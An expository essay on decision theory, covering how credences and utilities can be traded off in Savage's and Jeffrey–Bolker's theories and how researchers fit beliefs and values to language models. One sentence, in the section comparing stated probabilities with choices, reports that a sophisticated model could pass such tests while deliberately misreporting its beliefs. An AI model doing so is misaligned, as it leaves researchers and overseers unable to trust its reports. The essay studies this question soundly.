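Savage replied that the example misdescribes the prizes, because receiving $50 with his wife alive and receiving $50 with his wife dead are different prizes for Mr Smith. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage also remarked in the correspondence that his book had shown some awareness of the difficulty in its discussion of "small worlds", the simplified descriptions people use when making decisions.

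Redescribing the prizes is a reasonable account of what Mr Smith cares about, but it doesn't fit Savage's theory well. The theory needs acts that give the same prize in every state, so Mr Smith would have to rank an act that gives him "$50 with his wife alive" even if the operation kills her. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* has a similar example, in which an agent must rank an act that makes a coin flip decide whether there is a nuclear attack. Baccelli also objects that if every prize includes its state, the theory can't express state-dependent utility at all, although insurance economists use the idea routinely. People plausibly value money differently when they are ill, for instance. Redescription also leaves the arithmetic unchanged, since we can rescale the utilities of the new prizes in the same way as the old ones.

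Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that there may not even be a single natural choice of constant prize. Their example uses two currencies with an uncertain exchange rate. Suppose that a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen, and that an agent's bets in dollars imply a credence of 1/2 in each rate. Each yen is worth 1/100 of a dollar at the first rate and 1/150 at the second, so the agent will be more willing to bet yen on the first. The same method applied to bets in yen therefore gives credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

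Both sets of bets obey the axioms, and each gives a "unique" set of credences. The dollar and the yen can't both keep the same value across the two states, but we can't tell from the agent's choices which one does. Perhaps neither does, if shop prices also depend on the exchange rate. This is a stronger objection than Mr Smith's case, because we can't answer it by saying that one of the prizes is obviously special.

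### Prices in financial markets

Financial analysts regularly move value into probability in this way. Suppose investors think a boom and a slump are equally likely next year, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them in a slump because they will be poorer then. Ignoring interest, they will pay about 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 only in a boom, and about 67 cents for one that pays $1 only in a slump. A share that will be worth $120 in a boom and $60 in a slump then costs 1/3 × 120 + 2/3 × 60 = $80, although it will be worth $90 on average.

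Analysts call 1/3 and 2/3 risk-neutral probabilities, and together these form the risk-neutral measure. Someone who had these credences and valued a dollar equally in a boom and a slump would pay the same prices. If investors can trade every pattern of payments and prices allow no riskless profit, the prices determine exactly one risk-neutral measure. Analysts can then use it to price a complicated contract without knowing what anyone believes.

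The prices reflect only the product of investors' credence in each state and the value they place on an extra dollar there. To recover the credences, we would have to know how much more investors value a dollar in a slump than in a boom. Without that, we can't conclude from the measure that they think a slump twice as likely as a boom. The calculation also applies only to small trades, since a large one would change how rich the investors are in each state and therefore how much they value another dollar.

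### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's impossible acts by having the agent rank propositions, such as "I take the umbrella" or "it rains and I get wet". The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Bolker's theorem has an advantage over Savage's because it makes no essential use of prospects that a reasonable agent might consider impossible.

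In this theory a single ranking covers acts, states and results, and the agent also has credences about its own acts. The desirability of a proposition, V, is how good it would be to learn that it was true. If A and B can't both be true,

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, suppose you learn that you have won a trip to either Paris or Rome. This news is better than learning that you won the trip you like less, worse than learning that you won the one you like more, and closer in value to whichever you think more likely. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list this property, called averaging, among the theory's axioms, along with a complete and transitive ranking. The theory also assumes that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, and they point out that the expected values are the same however we divide the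 possibilities.

Probabilities come from comparing pieces of news that are equally good. Suppose you might win a red car or a blue one and don't care about the colour. If "a red car or nothing" is better news than "a blue car or nothing", you must think the red car more probable, because the first piece of news then leaves you less likely to get nothing. If the two are equally good news, you think the cars equally probable. A further axiom, impartiality, requires this test to give the same answer whatever outcome replaces "nothing".

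The test works only for propositions that are equally desirable. This leaves some freedom in the probabilities of propositions that aren't. If P and V represent an agent's preferences, then so do

P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d),

provided that the constants satisfy three conditions:

- ad − bc is above 0, which keeps the ranking in the same order.
- cV + d is above 0 for every proposition, which keeps the probabilities positive.
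- cV + d equals 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, which keeps the total probability at 1.

Suppose a job applicant thinks that success and failure are equally likely, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. The desirability of "success or failure", which is certain to be true, is then 0. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, we get:

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
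| Failure | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The applicant now looks more optimistic about her chances, but getting the job matters less to her and failing to get it matters more. "Success or failure" still has desirability 0, since 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. With c = −0.5 instead, success would have probability 0.25 and desirability 2. Her preferences are the same in all three descriptions.

This works in general because P and PV both add up when we combine propositions that can't both be true. The transformation gives P′ = cPV + dP and P′V′ = aPV + bP, so P′ and P′V′ add up in the same way, and V′, which is P′V′ divided by P′, is still a weighted average.

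Apart from the zero and unit of desirability, only c is free here, whereas with Savage's acts we could choose almost any credences for the states. If the agent doesn't care in itself how the fair coin lands, "heads" and "tails" are equally desirable, so the transformation leaves them equally probable. Jeffrey's agent ranks "it lands heads" against "it lands tails" as pieces of news, a comparison Savage's agent never makes.

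The limits on desirability determine how far c can vary. If a proposition that is certain to be true is assigned desirability 0, then d = 1. If desirabilities can be as high as 1,000 and as low as −1,000, c must lie between −0.001 and 0.001, or some probability would become negative. The probability of a proposition whose desirability is between −10 and 10 can then change by at most 1% of its original value. Larger percentage changes are possible only for propositions with desirabilities closer to the extremes.

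If desirability has no upper limit, c can't be negative, and if it has no lower limit, c can't be positive. So if desirability is unbounded in both directions, c must be 0. Then P′ = P, V′ is a positive affine transformation of V, and the agent's preferences fix its probabilities completely. In notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) called this case "classic" uniqueness and the other "weird". But unbounded desirability is a strong assumption. Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded, and unbounded utilities create difficulties when a tiny chance leads to an enormous prize.

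The von Neumann–Morgenstern theory does not allow this freedom. Suppose an agent's VNM utilities for three outcomes are 1, 0 and −1, so that it is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two. If we change the utilities to 2/3, 0 and −2, the gamble has an expected utility of −2/3, and an agent with these utilities would choose the middle outcome instead. Raising the chance of the best outcome to 3/4 would bring the expected utility back to 0, but the probabilities are part of the lottery's description, so this would be a different lottery, which the original agent strictly prefers to the middle outcome. Because the agent ranks lotteries with every possible set of probabilities, only positive affine transformations of its utilities leave its preferences unchanged.

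### Events as vectors

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on decision theory, rediscovered the idea in 2009, observing that different combinations of probability and utility can represent the same preferences. He connected it with a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on the subject, that an agent's probabilities are part of how it makes decisions and are no more objective than its values. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant later found a geometrical way to present the result, which the AI researcher Abram Demski wrote up.

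In their picture, each event is an arrow from the origin of a graph. Its horizontal length is the event's probability, P, and its height is PV, where V is the event's desirability. The arrow's steepness is therefore V, and the agent prefers steeper arrows. To combine two events that can't both happen, we place their arrows end to end, as in vector addition.

The axes are only a way of describing the arrows. If we rotate all the arrows by the same angle, the steepest is still the steepest, provided that none of them reaches or passes the vertical, where its probability would be zero or negative. But the rotation changes each arrow's horizontal length, so part of what we called probability becomes utility, or the reverse. Stretching or slanting the graph also preserves the ranking, as long as it doesn't produce a mirror image.

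In Demski's example, a traveller can take a left or a right path and may be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller doesn't yet know which path it will take, and gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 1/4. The last two columns show the result of rotating the arrows by 30° anticlockwise and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

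| World and path | P | V | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path (badlands) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Before the rotation, the left path has a desirability of 0.25 and the right path −0.25. Afterwards, their desirabilities are 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. The good results have become better but less probable. Each world still has a probability of 1/2, but the path and the world are no longer independent. The probability of Left World is now about 25% given that the traveller goes left, and about 69% given that it goes right.

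This is a very strange description of someone's beliefs. The traveller's choice of path doesn't affect which world it is in, and nothing in the story makes the choice evidence about that. Demski agreed that the correlation is weird but regarded it as a counterintuitive consequence of the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. Other axioms, such as Savage's, can exclude the rotation, but Demski considered that cheating. A traveller who is sure that the path and the world are independent has a good reason to reject the rotated numbers, but its preferences among the combinations don't reveal that belief.

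### Is this only a mathematical trick?

Some readers objected that the rotation is neat mathematics with no further significance. If we only have to preserve a ranking, we can write the numbers behind it as a ratio in many ways, and calling the denominator "probability" doesn't mean it represents a belief.

The rotated numbers have a better claim to be called probabilities than this objection suggests. They are positive, add up as probabilities should, and agree with the original numbers whenever two propositions are equally desirable. They pass every test for probability that Jeffrey's theory provides. The objector therefore needs a test that doesn't rely on preferences to show that they aren't the agent's credences. There are several arguments that credence is more than a summary of choice.

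Demski replied that the picture gives a more realistic account of agents. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, an agent must have preferences among arbitrary gambles, including ones whose probabilities are nothing like what it believes. In Jeffrey's theory, it only needs to compare events, given its current beliefs. People find it fairly easy to say which of two pieces of news they would rather hear, but almost impossible to compare complete descriptions of the world. An agent can therefore estimate how good each event would be without having a utility function to calculate it from.

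This is a good reason to take Jeffrey's theory seriously, but it doesn't show that the rotated description of the traveller is as accurate as the original. A theory can be realistic about which comparisons people make and still omit something about what they believe.

Demski also suggested, without working out the details, that a group whose members have different beliefs could combine their preferences by adding their arrows. This works if the members agree on how probable each option is, because the group's desirability for an option is then the average of theirs. If they disagree, the group can prefer an option that every member considers worse. Suppose one member gives option A a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 10, and option B a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 9. Another gives A a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1, and B a probability of 0.1 and a desirability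 of 0. Both prefer A, but adding the arrows gives A a desirability of 1.5/0.6 = 2.5 and B a desirability of 4.5/0.6 = 7.5, so the group prefers B.

Nesov made the more limited claim that neither probability nor utility is more objective for an agent whose preferences are already settled. Such an agent still isn't free to adopt probabilities that conflict with those preferences. But he thought probability has a more independent role for someone who starts with a world to learn about and only a vague idea of how to act in it.

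## What besides choice can tell beliefs from values

People form credences as they learn about the world, before deciding anything. Someone who sees the barometer fall becomes more confident of rain, whether or not she has plans for the day. If it then rains, her new credence was more accurate than her old one. A preference for tea over coffee can't be accurate or inaccurate in this way. Many philosophers conclude that credence is a real psychological state that helps to produce choices, not just a way to summarise them.

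### Credence as a response to evidence

One measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over many tosses of a fair coin, a credence of 1/2 in heads has an average inaccuracy of 0.25, and a credence of 3/4 has an average of about 0.31. An agent with either credence can make the same bets if we rescale its utilities, but the credence of 1/2 is more accurate. As Thoma explains, some philosophers treat accuracy as a special "epistemic" utility and use it to argue that credences should obey the rules of probability and that people should update them on new evidence. A confident forecast that a boat will sink has high epistemic utility if the boat sinks, however bad the sinking is for the boat's owner.

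The physicist E. T. Jaynes introduced probability without mentioning decisions in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). He imagined a robot that gives each statement a number for how plausible it is, and required it to reach the same number by every valid line of reasoning. For example, "rain and wind" must get the same number whether the robot judges rain first and then wind given rain, or wind first and then rain given wind. Building on work by Richard Cox, Jaynes showed that requirements of this kind lead to the ordinary rules of probability. The robot needs a measure of loss only when it has to act, and Jaynes thought such measures less firmly grounded than probabilities.

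The traveller's rotated probabilities in the previous section obey those rules too. But Jaynes also required the robot to assign equal plausibility to two possibilities when it has equivalent information about them. The traveller had no more reason to expect the badlands than the golden city. The rotation made the city less probable only because it was better, and how good a result would be is not evidence about whether it will happen.

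### Can a representation theorem tell us what someone believes?

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that theorems like Savage's can't establish what credences and utilities are, because they show only how we can represent an agent. We could represent a cash machine as a tireless human teller, but it would still be a machine. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. The theorem would assign Holmes the same credences and utilities as before, although these would no longer match his beliefs and desires.

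Meacham and Weisberg argue that people's actual credences and utilities are not the ones the theorem supplies, because too much else affects what people prefer. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off a desk. Many will drive across town to save $10 on groceries but not to save $10 on a computer. We can invent utilities that fit these choices, but then "utility" just means whatever is left of a preference after we take out belief.

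Defining credences and utilities as the numbers the theorem produces avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. His behaviour fits a puritan's utility function, so under this definition he has done nothing irrational, even though he has plainly failed to do what he wanted.

These examples will not persuade someone who thinks that beliefs and desires are only patterns in preferences. Such a person would ask in what sense Holmes could have Moriarty's beliefs if none of Holmes's preferences changed. The best answer is that Holmes would predict different things, notice different clues and be surprised by different events.

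### Evidence and accuracy also show in behaviour

We can tell that people respond to evidence only from what they say and do. Thoma describes a tradition in philosophy that starts from this point. Frank Ramsey used expected utility theory to infer people's credences from their behaviour. Donald Davidson argued that we can infer beliefs and desires from actions only by assuming that they fit together rationally, and he later extended the method to what people mean by their words. On this view, asking people what they believe doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is another action, and we can't interpret it without assuming something about the speaker's aims, such as a wish to tell the truth.

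Accuracy doesn't reveal which credence someone has either, because an agent may be wrong about whether a coin is fair. Updating on evidence doesn't help, since an agent with rescaled credences and utilities still bets the same way as the original agent after both hear a witness.

A long record can help, however. Suppose a weather forecaster bets as if the chance of rain were 10% on some days, 30% on others and 80% on others, and it rains on about that share of each group of days. The obvious explanation is that her credences follow the evidence and her bets follow her credences. We could instead suppose that she always triples the odds of rain, so that she believes rain is 56% likely on the 30% days, and that money is worth only a third as much to her when it rains. But then her error and her unusual values have to cancel exactly, and other errors have to cancel again when she bets on football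 or elections. The record of outcomes gives us a good reason to reject this description, although her bets alone don't.

This argument works only for well-informed agents. Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation implied a credence of 2/3 in her survival. If hospital records show that half of such patients survive, we still can't tell from them whether he is too optimistic or expects to enjoy money less as a widower.

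Behaviour includes more than choosing between options. The proof that we can exchange credence for utility concerns preferences among acts, and doesn't cover predictions, surprise, or statements about which of two events is more likely. Accepting these other kinds of behaviour as evidence means giving up the claim that choices contain all the evidence.

### Comparing how likely events are

For Savage, being more confident of rain than of snow means preferring to bet on rain. Edward Elliott, in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, treats confidence as a psychological quantity in its own right, so its link to betting preferences is a substantive claim rather than a definition. He asks why ratios of credences mean anything. A credence of 0.99 is three times a credence of 0.33, but 99°F is not three times as hot as 33°F.

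Sometimes comparisons of confidence are enough to explain the ratios. Suppose someone thinks that Ann, one of four runners in a race, is as likely to win as to lose, and that the other three are equally likely to win. This person must then give Ann a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6, so they consider Ann three times as likely to win as any other runner. Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti showed in 1976 that whenever only one set of probabilities fits a person's comparisons, those comparisons explain all the ratios.

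If the only possibilities are rain and no rain, and a person thinks rain more likely, any credence in rain between 1/2 and 1 fits that judgment. Elliott argues that the ratios between credences can then get their meaning partly from preferences. We first find a utility scale with equal steps, then ask how the person would trade steps in one event against steps in the other. Someone who will give up at most two steps if it stays dry to gain one step if it rains thinks rain twice as likely as dry weather.

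That calculation assumes that a step is worth the same in both kinds of weather, which choices can't confirm. Direct comparisons of confidence don't need the assumption. An agent who judges heads and tails equally likely has a credence of 1/2 in heads, not 3/4, whatever bets it makes. Suppose Mr Smith would rather bet on his wife's survival than on a fair coin landing heads, but tells us that the two are equally likely. We can conclude that his credence in her survival is 1/2 only if we trust what he says.

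### Paying people for accurate forecasts

Economists often try to get honest answers by paying for accuracy. Suppose we ask a farmer for the probability of a drought and she reports r. We pay her $100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if there is a drought and $100 × (1 − r²) if there isn't. If her credence is p, her expected payment changes with r at a rate of $200 × (p − r), so it is highest when r = p. Someone who wants only to maximise expected dollars will therefore report their true credence.

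Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988) that such methods give wrong probabilities when people have other stakes in the event. Suppose the farmer thinks a drought is 30% likely. A drought would ruin her crop and make an extra dollar worth twice as much to her.

| Report | Payment if drought | Payment if no drought | Average payment | Average, counting drought dollars twice |
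|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $51.00 | $91.00 | $79.00 | 94.3 |
| 46% | $70.84 | $78.84 | $76.44 | 97.7 |

Reporting 46% costs her $2.56 on average but gets her about $20 more when she needs it most, so the false report is a form of insurance. A neighbour with no crops and a real credence of 46% would also report 46%.

Smaller payments don't solve the problem, because each dollar is still worth twice as much to her in a drought. Paying in tickets for a prize draw instead of cash removes the effect of ordinary caution about money, but the prize would also be worth more to her in a drought. We could correct her report if we knew how much more the payment is worth to her in a drought, but her choices don't reveal that. The practical solution is to ask someone with no stake in the weather.

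It is harder still to know what counts as a stake for a computer program. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that paying people for accuracy relies on an assumption about their preferences, such as that they want more money. We cannot safely make a comparable assumption about a language model.

### Inferring goals from imperfect choices

Inferring values is also difficult when the agent may make mistakes. A father who leaves his queen exposed in a game of chess may have made an error, or he may want his daughter to win. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied the general problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divided an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. Many combinations produce the same behaviour:

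- a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does
- a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces those actions
- a planner that always does the worst thing possible, with a reward for doing anything other than what the agent does

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't exclude these combinations by choosing the simplest explanation. Each takes only a few more lines to write down than a description of the agent's behaviour, so each is almost as simple as any explanation could be. A true account of someone's values and biases is probably more complicated, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes.

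People nevertheless judge one another's goals fairly well, because they make further assumptions. For example, they take regret as a sign that something was a mistake. With a strong enough assumption about planning, researchers can also infer rewards mathematically. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch (2021) considered agents that choose better actions more often, according to a known rule. They showed that observing such an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to a constant, while observing it in only one is not enough. This still requires knowing how the agent makes decisions. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) showed that even a slightly wrong assumption about how an agent plans can lead to large errors about its rewards.

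### Fitting utilities to language models

Language models offer kinds of evidence that people don't. Researchers can ask a model for a probability in one conversation and for a choice in another, without the first answer affecting the second. They can also repeat a question many times and examine the model's internal activity.

In the *Utility Engineering* study described earlier, Mazeika and colleagues used 23 models and a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They usually repeated each choice ten times, with the outcomes in both orders. To turn the answers into utilities, they fitted a mean μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y was

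Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. In this method, a large difference in utility means that the model chooses very consistently.

One test of expected utility fitted utilities to lotteries, such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", as well as to other outcomes. It then compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction the two match automatically, because lotteries define the scale. In this test the scale came from how consistently the models chose, so the two could have differed.

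The average error fell with scale, which the researchers measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They found the same trend when they didn't state the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be an average over the possible Democratic winners. The correlation between MMLU score and error on these questions was −0.68. An error on them could come from the model's credences or its utilities.

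Other measures also improved with scale. The chance of finding a cycle in a model's preferences fell below 1% in the largest models. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers averaged over the two orders and counted this as indifference, which makes the models look more coherent. That interpretation is plausible for a model that has to pick something, but someone else could count the same answers as inconsistent.

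### Do the fitted utilities measure values?

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is a fairly easy test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a harder one in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes from the same list, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so how often it chooses A should never fall as A improves.

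GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply increase with scale. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, a utility function that fits the original outcomes can be a poor guide to slightly different ones.

Models can also be inconsistent when they estimate someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements, such as how much a person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function came close to fitting the answers. This matters for software that uses such judgements to act on a person's behalf, but it doesn't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent.

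In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether fitted utilities affect how hard a model works. Utilities fitted to seven models predicted 94.4% of new choices between outcomes. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, since judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged them to try harder.

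The models may not care about the outcomes they choose, or they may not believe that the sponsor exists, so the problem of separating belief from value comes up again. Zhou and Ackerman have some evidence against the second explanation, because the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful. But the models may have just reacted to harmful words in the request. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats a preference as something to infer and then test in new situations, rather than equating it with any one answer or action.

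### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

Yamin and colleagues found a way to test a model's stated probabilities without assuming anything specific about its utilities. They gave four models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a condition. In separate conversations, the models had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

If the stated probability contains all the information the model has about a patient's condition, the model's choice of whether to diagnose the patient should give no further information about who is ill. Suppose the model gives 100 patients the same probability but diagnoses only some of them, and those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Its choices must then reflect information that the stated probability left out. All four models' choices added such information on all four medical tasks, though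 the effect was mostly small. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6% on average for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

The other requirement is that a higher stated probability of illness should move the model towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. This clearly held in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task and clearly failed in one.

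These tests show whether a stated probability contains the right information, but not whether it is on the right scale. A model that always tripled the odds in its reports would do just as well, because its reports would still rank the patients in the same order. We could explain its choices by rescaling its utilities. Yamin and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

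In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) then treated the models' stated probabilities as their beliefs and inferred their values. For example, if a model has to either diagnose an illness or rule it out, and diagnoses whenever it states a probability above 20%, it acts as if missing the illness were four times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the models' own ratings of how bad each error is, along with the ratings the researchers inferred.

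| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, with the true probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 98.8 |

The inferred costs have a built-in advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. In some settings, the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to match. But the models clearly described their own priorities poorly.

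The researchers told the models the true probability. If this changed only the models' beliefs, replacing the old probabilities with the true ones and keeping the old costs should predict how much their decisions improved. But the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers also used new costs fitted to the new decisions, though some of that rise comes from the refitting. Still, the models deferred less once they had an explicit probability, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Giving them the probability was meant to change only their beliefs, but it also changed what looked like their values.

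*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the best evidence so far that capable models act on something like a credence. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models for 16 answers about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Three answers were probability judgements and 13 were decisions. They then tried to predict some of a model's answers from the others, using a single number for its belief about each case. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. Predicting from one stated probability worked more than 90% as well as predicting from all the other answers together.

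Some decisions came with explicit payoffs. A model might win 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if an event happened and lose 1 point if it didn't, so it should accept when its credence is above 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%. The same decisions also appeared as instructions to act above a certain probability, or as penalties for different errors. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded another way. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds were plotted, stayed close to the correct thresholds in all three versions.

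Setting the payoffs lets us check the scale of a stated probability. A model that adopts the payoffs and believes an event is 25% likely will accept the bet that wins 4 points and refuse the one that wins 2. If it tripled the odds in its reports, it would say 50% but still refuse the second bet, which it should accept at that probability. This check works only if the model adopts the payoffs, and Yamin and colleagues found that models often adopt stated costs only partly. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also specifies the utilities and uses tasks with known correct probabilities, which makes it easier to trace a bad decision to its cause.

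Smolin and Wilder's work also suggests how some mismatches between a model's words and choices could arise without misreporting. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before the answer. A model that states a probability in one conversation and chooses in another may therefore have formed a different belief in each.

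### Looking for separate beliefs and values inside a model

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But a probe can detect information that a model never uses, so better evidence would come from changing the internal activity and seeing what else changes.

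Suppose a model gives a 25% probability that a patient is ill, and refuses a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. Researchers find an internal quantity that seems to represent this probability, and alter it to triple the odds of illness. If the quantity does represent the probability, the model should now give 50%, accept the bet, and give a higher probability that further medical tests will come back positive. Its preferences among certain outcomes should stay the same.

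Suppose the researchers instead find a quantity that represents how much a point is worth if the patient is ill, and triple it. The model should accept the same bet but still output 25% and make the same predictions about the tests. If the researchers could make each change without the other, they would have strong evidence that the model contains separate beliefs and values. If every change to one also altered the other, the line between them would depend partly on how we chose to describe the model.

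## Small chances of enormous value

If the status quo has utility 0 and a modest benefit has utility 1, another outcome has utility 1,000 only if the agent is indifferent between getting the benefit for certain and taking a 1-in-1,000 chance of that outcome, with the status quo otherwise. A 1-in-N chance of N units of utility therefore equals one sure unit by construction.

The same holds for lives or money only if utility is proportional to them, which the axioms don't require. The table compares three agents that obey the axioms and care only about how many people they save, n. It shows how many people a long shot must save to be as good as saving one person for certain.

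| Utility of saving n people | With a 1-in-1,000 chance | With a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 | 1 million |
| √n | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| n/(n + 1,000) | 1 million | No number is enough |

The third agent's utility is bounded, staying below 1 however many people it saves. Saving one person for certain has utility 1/1,001, so a chance of 1/1,001 or less of saving any number of people is always worse.

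The first two agents are fanatical. Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good and any probability p, however small, a chance p of some large enough prize is better. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that an expected-utility maximiser is fanatical exactly when its utility has no upper limit. Without a limit, some prize has more than 1/p times the utility of the sure good, so a chance p of that prize is better. An agent with a cautious risk function is still fanatical, but the prize has to be larger.

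### What continuity adds

Continuity does require all three agents to accept some small enough risk of the worst outcome for any improvement, just as it required an agent to accept some chance of death to get $100 instead of $40. Suppose an agent's utilities are 0 for human extinction, 0.999999 for the world as it is, and 1 for the same world with one more good film in it. It will accept any risk of extinction below one in a million to get the film. If the world as it is had a utility of 1 − 10⁻³⁰, the agent would accept only risks below 10⁻³⁰.

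Continuity also implies that, for any particular prize, there is a chance so small that the agent would rather have a given sure benefit. This is compatible with fanaticism, which requires that, for any particular chance, however small, the agent would prefer the gamble if the prize were large enough. An agent that values each life equally satisfies both conditions, as long as every lottery has finitely many outcomes.

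### The St Petersburg game

A dealer tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 units of utility if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ, so each result adds 1 to the expected utility. There are infinitely many results, so the total is infinite. Yet someone who gives up 100 units of utility to play will lose 63 times out of 64, because the prize exceeds 100 only if the first six tosses are all tails.

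The original version offered money, and Daniel Bernoulli's idea that extra money is worth less to richer people seems to solve it. If utility is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ducats won, the game has an expected utility of 2, the same as 4 ducats for certain. But the dealer can offer larger prizes. Prizes of 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 ducats have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and if the utilities keep doubling, the expected utility is infinite again. According to Beckstead and Thomas, Karl Menger had observed by 1934 that a game like this exists for any utility function without an upper limit.

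If the dealer can't pay more than 2³⁰ units, or about a billion, the game is worth only 31 units. Almost all of its supposed value comes from prizes that no real dealer could pay. But a version with unlimited prizes still causes a problem for the theory, because the player would prefer a ticket for another game to any prize they could win.

### Why infinite lotteries require bounded utility

Unbounded utility causes no contradiction when each lottery has finitely many possible outcomes. Every such lottery has a best prize, so its expected utility is finite. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then a lottery that gives A with probability [u(B) − u(C)]/[u(A) − u(C)] and C otherwise is as good as B, as continuity requires.

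If the same axioms apply to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, utility must be bounded. Suppose utility has no upper limit, and let "nothing" have utility 0 and some benefit B have utility 1.

1. For every n, choose a prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. Let G be the lottery that gives the nth prize with probability 1/2ⁿ.
2. Let G(k) be the same lottery with every prize after the kth replaced by nothing. Each of the first k prizes adds at least 1, so the expected utility of G(k) is at least k.
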